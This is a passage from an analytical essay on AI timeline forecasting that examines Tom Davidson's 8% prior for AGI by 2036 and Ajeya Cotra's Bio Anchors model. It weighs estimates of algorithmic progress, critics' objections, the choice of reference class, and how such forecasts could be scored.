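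Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. The AI Futures Project, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), gives a similar range, from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. It adds that GATE, a related Epoch AI model, gives 2034.

But faster growth may not account for the whole move to 2030. Raising the growth of effective compute to 12-fold a year only moves the date in Davidson's model from 2040 to late 2034. Reaching about 2030 also requires cutting the compute needed for AGI from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32. The lower figure combines a guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research with Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute full automation would take. This cut alone moves the date to 2032, more than faster growth does.

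The guess of 2.5% is hard to base on data, and 1% or 10% would be about as defensible. Anyone who makes this second change is setting a new target based on their judgment of how capable current AI is, and is no longer correcting a forecast with measurements.

### Why the forecast for algorithms was so low

Cotra warned that she had done very little research into algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any of the model's other three main components.

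Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which Davidson also used in his 8% calculation. Hernandez and Brown took six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched the score of the first, AlexNet, on the ImageNet test. The computation needed fell 44-fold over that period, which means it halved about every 16 months, an improvement of roughly 1.7 times a year. Commercial programs for certain scheduling and planning problems had improved slightly faster over 21 years. An older survey of six fields, which Cotra knew mainly from a colleague's summary, suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months.

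She then lowered the rate because researchers had been able to work directly on ImageNet scores, but could not work directly on reducing the compute needed for transformative AI, which nobody had built. Transformative AI might also require separate advances in several areas, such as vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would prefer to raise the rate instead.

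Lowering the rate from 1.7 to 1.3 caused about a third of the eventual error, measured in powers of ten. Using the ImageNet rate unchanged would have left the other two-thirds, since Epoch AI's estimate for language models is about 3. Alexander attributes the gap between those two rates to the difficulty of the tasks. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. Matching a 2012 ImageNet score had become an easy task by 2019, while developers of leading AI systems are always working on hard ones.

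Faster algorithms bring AGI closer in Bio Anchors and the takeoff model, but they have the opposite effect in the main compute calculation behind the 8%.

### How well does anyone know the real rate?

Epoch AI's threefold figure may need correcting too. In December 2025, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that the rate might be as high as 60 times a year. This was an estimate of catch-up progress, which is how fast the computation needed to match an existing model falls after that model's release.

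Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that a few models accounted for most of the result. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. A later model that matches one of them with much less compute therefore looks like a great advance, even though much of the difference comes from the earlier developer's inefficiency. Shah expected the method to give results similar to previous work if those models were excluded. But the same data still show improvements of 16 to 26 times a year at some levels of capability that don't include those models.

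At the other extreme, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* breaks the gains down into individual inventions and finds that many of them are small. Networks that use only some of their parameters for each word might cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Five other well-known changes to the design and training of language models together save less than a factor of 1.5, and the essay allows another factor of two for tricks that nobody has measured properly. Together, these multiply to about nine. An improvement of threefold a year would compound to 27-fold in three years, so much of the progress must have come from elsewhere. Some of it came from inventions that let models handle much longer texts, which the essay treats separately.

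These disagreements matter a great deal in a model with a compute target. If training compute grows 3.6 times a year throughout, the year in which effective compute has grown by 12 powers of ten depends on algorithms as follows:

| Improvement in algorithms per year | Basis | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Cotra's forecast | 2038 |
| 1.7 times | ImageNet study, unadjusted | 2035 |
| 3 times | Epoch AI | 2032 |
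| 16 times | Low end of the range without the disputed models | 2027 |
| 60 times | MIRI researcher's estimate | 2025 |

The forecast in the last row is wrong, because 2025 has passed without AGI. Either the target is more than 12 powers of ten away, or the rate of catch-up progress is the wrong one to multiply by. The second explanation is at least partly true, because matching an existing model with less compute is easier than improving on the best model, and Bio Anchors requires the rate of progress for the best models.

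### Why a target makes the forecast so sensitive

Cotra didn't use a single target. She spread her probability over a wide range of possible compute requirements, and the chance of transformative AI by a given year is the share of that range that developers can afford by then. As a simplified version, suppose someone in 2020 put the most likely requirement at 12 powers of ten beyond GPT-3, with a roughly two-thirds chance that the true figure was within four powers of ten of that. (The calculation uses a bell curve.)

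The next table compares this person's probability for the end of 2036 with the result of Davidson's formula, m / (K + n + m), where m is the growth in compute still to come. K is 27.4 and n is 17.7, as in his main compute calculation. Davidson counted only actual training compute, so using effective compute here is only for comparison.

| Growth in effective compute from mid-2020 | With a target | Davidson's formula |
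|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times a year throughout | 24% | 17% |
| 10.7 times a year until mid-2026, then 3.6 | 50% | 21% |
| 10.7 times a year throughout | 89% | 27% |

Faster growth in compute takes the first forecaster through the middle of her range, where most of her probability is. Davidson's formula doesn't concentrate probability in this way. In 2020 it gave AGI an even chance only after compute had grown by another 45 powers of ten, so a few more or fewer powers of ten make little difference to its forecast.

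The absence of AGI also changes the two methods' forecasts by different amounts. In the middle row, effective compute grows by about six powers of ten by mid-2026. The forecaster with a target had given only a 7% chance that this much growth would be enough for AGI, so its absence lowers her forecast only slightly, from 50% to 46%. In Davidson's formula, the same growth counts as six powers of ten of failure, which lowers the forecast from 21% to 10%.

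The middle row is probably the most realistic, because spending can't keep rising at its recent pace for another decade. It also shows how much the early date depends on growth that hasn't happened yet. If effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year until mid-2026 and then slowed to 3.6, it would reach the 12 powers of ten around the end of 2036 instead of in 2032. If it had slowed to 2.5, it would reach them in 2041.

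Sensitivity to new data helps only if the target is roughly right, and nobody has been able to test the target. The report card covers growth rates. Correcting them gives a date that matches current opinion, which Alexander treats as evidence that the rest of the model was sound. But this match is weak support for the target, because some of the best-known current forecasts come from people who work with descendants of the same model. The AI Futures Project includes Bio Anchors among the predecessors of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which also relies on effective compute.

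### What the critics of 2021 and 2022 got right

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, rejected the approach. He didn't believe that the amount of computation in brains or evolution could be used to estimate how much an AI would need. He also expected a new way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant, just as no amount of extra effort would have produced an aeroplane in 1900 but the right design did soon afterwards. He argued that even if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then, so Cotra's date was too late either way.

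Yudkowsky has done better than Cotra so far on the date of AGI, since most people who follow AI closely now expect it well before the 2050s. Alexander thinks Yudkowsky has not done better on the reason, because no new approach has replaced the training of ever larger neural networks. Progress did speed up around 2024 with the first reasoning models, but Alexander considers this change too small to count as what Yudkowsky predicted.

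Reasoning models get part of their ability from computation they do while answering a question, which Cotra's model leaves out because it isn't training compute. If the best systems improve for reasons the model doesn't measure, corrected growth rates can give the right date by luck. But extra computation at the time of use soon gets expensive, and can cost more than paying a person to do the job, so it may have given AI a single large boost without changing the longer trend.

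Yudkowsky's doubts about the biological anchors are harder to settle. Alexander replies that the choice of anchors hardly matters, because the highest and lowest cancel out and because keeping only the most plausible one, based on the human brain and tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result. This makes the average more stable, but doesn't show that any anchor is connected to the compute actually required. The AI Futures Project has in effect sided with Yudkowsky on this point. It still uses effective compute, but estimates the requirement by extrapolating METR's time horizons rather than by comparison with brains.

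Alexander also thinks METR's results have ruled out the anchor based on tasks of a few seconds, because AI can already do much longer tasks without being AGI. But Cotra's horizon measured how long a model must work before it can learn from the outcome, whereas METR's measures the length of the tasks it can complete once trained. A model that learned mainly by predicting the next word can complete a programming task lasting hours. If anything, this supports Cotra's 2022 decision to give more weight to short horizons.

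The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the long-running trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years, and if computing power keeps getting cheaper for long enough, a developer can eventually afford almost any compute target. The assumption has mattered less than nostalgebraist expected, because spending and algorithms have contributed so much of the growth. But nostalgebraist also remarked, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms was based on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things, which turned out to be the most accurate criticism any of the three critics made.

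Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had two more years of data than Cotra and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also pointed out that her model used one fixed rate for algorithmic progress and another for the fall in hardware prices. This made the forecast overconfident, because it included uncertainty about how much compute transformative AI would need but not about how fast developers were approaching that amount. The model gave only about a 9% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, which is close to the date the corrected inputs now give.

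The simplified example shows how much his suggestion could have mattered. Someone certain of growth at 3.6 times a year would have put the chance of reaching the target by the end of 2036 at 24%. Allowing a one in five chance that the rate was 10.7 times a year would have raised that to 37%, without any new evidence about AI. In Davidson's formula, the same allowance raises the chance only from 17% to 19%.

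## Was 8% a reasonable estimate on the evidence of 2021?

An estimate of 8% was defensible as a prior in 2021, but it would have been somewhat low as a complete forecast even then, because the surveys and models that Davidson left out mostly gave higher figures. Whether the number was right, whether the method was sound and whether readers used the result properly are separate questions.

Suppose a doctor knows that 8% of people with a certain kind of cough have pneumonia, and she has a patient's chest X-ray on her desk. Even if the 8% is accurate and based on good records, she should look at the X-ray before treating him. In Davidson's case, the state of AI research is the equivalent of the X-ray, and people disagree about how much anyone could have learned from it in March 2021.

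### What was public by March 2021

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. Earlier language models usually needed extra training for each new task, but GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its prompt. It also wrote short news articles that people could barely tell from human ones. It contradicted itself in longer texts and was unreliable at arithmetic with larger numbers.

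In January 2020, OpenAI researchers reported scaling laws for language models. A model's error in predicting text fell smoothly as developers increased its size, data and compute over many powers of ten. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the researchers' measure of error by roughly a tenth. In October they reported similar patterns for images, video and mathematical problems. These results were a good reason to expect larger models to be better, but nobody could tell from them which tasks a model with a given error could do.

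Then in November, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for about 50 years. Its predictions were often as accurate as laboratory measurements. This was strong evidence that AI could solve hard scientific problems, but weaker evidence about AGI, because AlphaFold 2 only predicted protein shapes.

Davidson's calculation includes GPT-3 only as a training run of a certain size and cost that didn't produce AGI. He acknowledges a related drawback in how he counts researchers. People join a field when it is making progress, so rapid growth in their number is a sign of progress, but his model doesn't treat it as one.

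He explains when it makes sense to ignore so much evidence. His method is unsuitable for forecasting the next iPhone once Apple has announced the release date, because the excluded evidence would then be far better than the prior. It is also a poor choice when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. The scaling laws resembled the transistor trend in that they let people extrapolate a model's error, but nobody knew what level of error would amount to AGI.

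### What people concluded from the same evidence

In the autumn of 2020, after GPT-3 and the first scaling laws, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds of a "point of no return" by 2030, and Ajeya Cotra gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. In 2021, when AlphaFold 2 was also public, Eli Lifland and Holden Karnofsky still put the date of even odds at about 2060.

Some people in the industry may also have had short timelines. A participant in a later online discussion said, from memory and without sources, that leading figures at OpenAI and DeepMind had expected AGI in roughly the second half of the 2020s and had correctly anticipated the next two years of progress. The same person said that Cotra and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had anticipated that progress too but expected AGI to take about 30 years. If so, someone could correctly predict the next two years of AI progress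 and still expect AGI to be decades away.

A forecaster starting from 8% has to double the odds to reach Cotra's 15% and multiply them by 11.5 to reach Kokotajlo's 50%. Kokotajlo's forecast was also for a date six years earlier, so the real difference between the two was larger still, though they were forecasting slightly different events. When well-informed people read the same papers and disagree this much, the evidence is far less conclusive than an announced release date, and a separate estimate of what to believe before reading the papers is useful. The disagreement doesn't show that the truth lay in the middle, and people who follow AI closely have since moved a long way towards Kokotajlo's view.

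Davidson also listed adjustments for readers to consider. The limits of current AI systems should lower the probability for the next few years. Surveys of AI researchers should raise it for anyone who trusted them, and so should Cotra's model, which gave slightly higher probabilities than his. Economic history pointed both ways, because American income per head had grown at a steady rate for 150 years, while models of world output over thousands of years predicted an acceleration. He quantified only the first adjustment. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 lowers his 8% to 4.6%. A reader who then gave substantial weight to Cotra's 15% and the survey's 20% could still have ended up above 8%, as Karnofsky did with his "more than 10%".

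### An argument against dismissing AGI

Davidson calls his result a starting point. As an example, he imagines a reader who settles on a prior of 5% and then asks whether the remaining evidence points higher, lower or in no clear direction. He expected people to reach different priors with the same method, and published an online tool so they could enter their own inputs. His range of 1–18% is also wide, though people usually quote a single number.

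In 2021, such a prior was mainly useful as an argument against dismissing the possibility of AGI by 2036. A sceptic might have put the chance at one in a thousand solely because researchers had been trying since 1956 without success. To get that result from the calendar-year calculation, she would need a first-trial probability of about 1/16,000, which implies that in 1956 the new field had about a 0.6% chance of reaching one of its central aims within a century. Few people would give such low odds to a serious, well-funded science whose aim most experts think is achievable. If she wouldn't either, she needs another reason for her estimate, such as a particular ability that AI lacks and that nobody knows how to supply.

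This argument still holds, whether the best prior was 4%, 8% or 15%. But Davidson also concluded that the years of failure should limit confidence in very short timelines. He found that counting failures from 1956 tends to keep the probability of AGI by 2036 below 15%, even with generous starting odds. A reader inclined to believe Kokotajlo in 2021 could easily have taken this as a reason to discount him. That would have been a misreading, because Kokotajlo was relying on the evidence that Davidson's method leaves out.

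### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

A commenter on an online copy of Epoch AI's guide rejected the method outright, objecting that inventions don't come from a series of trials with equal odds. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb even if thousands of them had worked on it for hundreds of years. The commenter argued that early attempts at an invention have practically no chance, but success quickly becomes almost inevitable once people understand what the invention requires and can supply it. On this view, there is no clear first trial, and knowing its odds would not help anyone estimate the odds of later trials.

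Another commenter cited Thomas Edison in reply, who tried thousands of plant materials as filaments for his bulb. Carbonised cotton thread would have worked even if he had tried it first, and until he tried it, each new material had about the same chance of working as the last. The critic answered that Edison's search came at the end of a long effort. Humphry Davy had experimented with electric light at the start of the nineteenth century, and others had designed dozens of incandescent bulbs before Edison's. A constant chance of success may describe the final search for a filament, but not the whole history of electric lighting.

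Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic. He replies that anyone who thinks AGI was impossible in the first ten years can start counting in 1966, though he concedes that the chance would not really have jumped from zero that year. He also suggests using versions of his model in which AGI requires several separate achievements. These make early success very unlikely and change the result for 2036 by less than a factor of two.

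His best reply is that the estimate doesn't require AI research to consist of trials. The inputs amount to a curve for how long AGI might take, and people can judge directly whether that curve expresses a sensible amount of doubt. In the calendar-year calculation, it gives a 33% chance of success within 150 years of starting, 50% within 300, 67% within 600 and 80% within 1,200. He argues that any other reasonable curve with the same starting odds and the same response to failure would change the probability for 2036 by less than a factor of two. He admits that the argument isn't conclusive, and lists 11 other families of curves that he had looked at only briefly.

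This deals with the complaint that a first-trial probability is meaningless, since 1/300 is simply a short way of describing the curve. It doesn't deal with the critic's other point, that the chance of success depends on how many pieces are still missing. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist and one of the report's academic reviewers, raised a similar problem. If AGI needs a sequence of three breakthroughs, he wrote, the inputs have to be recalculated after each one. If GPT-3 was such a breakthrough, Davidson's method could not take account of it. Nor can the method express a belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 and not before or after, which is the sort of belief a person might form by watching the missing pieces fall into place. (The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser reviewed the report too, and he discusses the problem of trials at greater length in his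 reply to them.)

### Which projects belong in the comparison?

The starting odds depend mostly on Davidson's list of 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields succeeded in building. Because the list includes only successes, it can't be used to estimate how often such projects fail. Davidson tried to correct for this selection bias by choosing a 25% chance within 100 years.

That correction implies that only a quarter of all such projects finish within 100 years. At least half of the listed projects did, since their median time was 75 years, so the list must be missing at least one failure for every success on it. If the true ratio were ten failures to one success, the chance of finishing within a century would be about 5%, and the calendar-year estimate for 2036 would fall from 4.2% to about 0.8%. The full mixture would fall by less, because the two biological anchors don't use this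 input. Nobody has counted the failures, so the correction is a guess, and the true ratio could easily be several times higher.

AI seemed a better prospect than the average failed project because most experts thought AGI was possible in principle and the human brain shows that a generally intelligent system can exist. Davidson uses these points when considering whether his method would give absurdly high odds to the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. No serious scientific field is working on either, people have waited or searched for them for a very long time, and there is much more reason to think them impossible. Including these facts in the model lowers the odds for both.

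More ordinary technologies are a harder test of the prior. A forum reader pointed out that it should also apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age, and Davidson agreed that the framework could cover them. If ten transformative technologies each had AGI's 8% chance over 16 years, 0.8 of them would arrive in that time on average, or one every 20 years. That is the highest rate he considered believable when he set his upper bound on the starting odds. Half of the 8% comes from the rapid growth of AI research budgets, and he would presumably reply that few of the other technologies have budgets growing as fast.

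Others thought the starting odds were too low. Another forum reader was still tempted by Laplace's rule, and one argument for higher odds is that the participants at Dartmouth in 1956 were very optimistic. Davidson accepted their optimism as some reason to raise the first-trial probability, though not to the 50% that Laplace's rule implies. He also showed that the rule gives strange results once there is any doubt that AGI is possible. If AGI is given a 20% chance of being impossible and Laplace's rule is applied to the rest, 64 years of failure raise that 20% to over 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 2%. With the same initial 20% but a lower first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is higher, at 6.3%.

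Depending on the comparisons chosen, the prior could therefore be well below 8% or moderately above it. The best way to narrow the range would be to test the method on other technologies. Davidson suggested listing things that people in 1920 expected to be important in the twentieth century and checking how well the method would have predicted them, but he left this to future research. Without such a test, there is no evidence that technologies assigned an 8% chance by this method arrive about 8% of the time.

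### One number for different kinds of doubt

Halpern thought this estimate was probably as reasonable as any other single estimate, and he called the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen. But he would not have bet money on its conclusions, and he objected to using a single probability at all.

Davidson averaged several quite different estimates to get 8%, and that single number doesn't show how much they differed. Similarly, a 50% chance of heads doesn't show whether someone knows the coin is fair or has no idea how it is weighted. Halpern would have kept the separate estimates, with a weight on each, and used a decision rule that accounts for how much they differ. He also suspected that ten clever people could think of many relevant factors that the report had missed, such as a government turning against AI research.

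In his reply, Davidson worked through an example of a funder deciding whether to invest in AI safety:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far away |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Five estimates have equal weight, and only one of them implies that AGI is near. Investing is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. Not investing is worth 1 either way, so a funder who goes by averages keeps the money. Halpern's rule compares choices by regret, the amount by which a choice falls short of the best one. Investing can fall short by at most 1, but not investing can fall short by 2, so the more cautious funder invests.

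With these invented payoffs, a funder who maximizes expected value should invest only if the chance that AGI is near is above one in three. The funder would therefore not invest at 8% or 18%, but would at 50%. If preparing early were worth 20 instead of 3, even 8% would be enough. Whether an error in the estimate matters depends on where the threshold is, and a report that gives only probabilities doesn't show where that is. Davidson agreed that the decision rule mattered but said he had wanted to begin with the simplest version of the analysis. He also accepted that his results were one perspective and not a comprehensive study.

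### How people quoted it

A prior that omits what may be the best evidence can mislead when people quote it alone. Davidson lists this omission among the framework's weaknesses and notes that some people consider evidence about how close AI is to AGI the most important. His defence is that he labelled the result clearly and told readers how to adjust it.

The labels were less clear than they could have been. He says his answer won't tell readers their all-things-considered probability, but he also calls the weighted average that produces the 8% an "all-things-considered judgment". There he means that he has considered all the versions of his own model, but a reader who turned straight to the conclusion could reasonably think he meant all the evidence. He also published a curve of probabilities for every year to 2100, which looks just like a forecast. His conclusion does give a lower figure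 of 4.6%, which allows only for AGI being out of reach until the end of 2025, but he presents it as a caveat, so a reader who wanted one number would naturally take the 8%.

The economist Robin Hanson reviewed a draft in December 2020. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) begins by saying that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction, so a reader who trusts the author can skip the rest. In less ideal papers, he says, readers have to dig for key assumptions scattered throughout. The published version of the report has a table of its main inputs in the executive summary, which partly addresses this complaint. But the table gives no reasons for the inputs, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 means little to someone who hasn't read the argument for it.

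Clear examples of anyone presenting the 8% as a complete forecast are hard to find, and its best-known users were careful. Karnofsky used it to argue about the burden of proof, and Nick Beckstead took it as one starting point among several. An online catalogue's abstract of Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) contains a milder error. It gives the 5–35% range for 2100 as the estimated chance that AGI "will be developed", and describes the method as combining uninformative priors with inside views. Davidson deliberately set inside views aside, so the abstract would lead readers to think, wrongly, that the estimate already took the state of AI into account. Comparison tables create a similar risk when they put the 8% beside forecasts that used all the available evidence.

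### Scoring the estimate

Someone will probably want to score these forecasts in 2037. A common method is the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. The penalty is zero if she was certain and right, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. She can't expect to improve her score by stating a probability she doesn't believe.

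| Forecast for AGI by 2036 | Penalty if AGI arrives | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 8% | 2.53 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

If the true chance of AGI by 2036 is q, the expected penalty for saying 8% is

2.53 × q + 0.08 × (1 − q)

Under logarithmic scoring, 8% has a better expected score than 50% only if the true chance is below about 25%, and a better one than 20% only if the true chance is below about 13%. It does better than the sceptic's 0.1% unless the true chance is below about 2%. So 8% was very likely to be an improvement on dismissing AGI, but much less certain to be an improvement on the higher estimates.

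For judging a forecast made in 2021, the "true chance" has to be the probability that someone would have given after drawing the best possible conclusions from the evidence of 2021. Current forecasts don't measure that probability, because they draw on more than five years of results that nobody had then. Many of those results were surprising at the time, including progress on mathematics that most forecasters expected to take years longer. Current forecasts also disagree. Metaculus users now put the chance of general AI by 2036 above 50%, which would make 50% a better forecast than 8%, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put it below 20%, which would make 8% the better one.

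The outcome in 2036 won't show whether 8% was reasonable either. If AGI has arrived by then, the forecaster who said 50% will have given that result 6.25 times the probability that Davidson did. Someone who initially thought each forecast equally likely to be the better one should then be about 86% confident in the higher one. If AGI hasn't arrived, Davidson will have given that result 1.84 times the probability that the other forecaster did, and the same person should be only about 65% confident in the 8% forecast. These calculations also assume that the outcome depends on how hard AGI is to build. If a war or a long government ban delayed AGI past 2036, the 8% forecast would score well for reasons unrelated to the argument behind it.

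A long record of similar forecasts would be much more informative, so Davidson's proposed test on the technologies of 1920 would be valuable. But if 8% were the right figure for such technologies, the test would typically need the outcomes of more than 50 independent cases to favour 8% over 20% by odds of 20 to 1.
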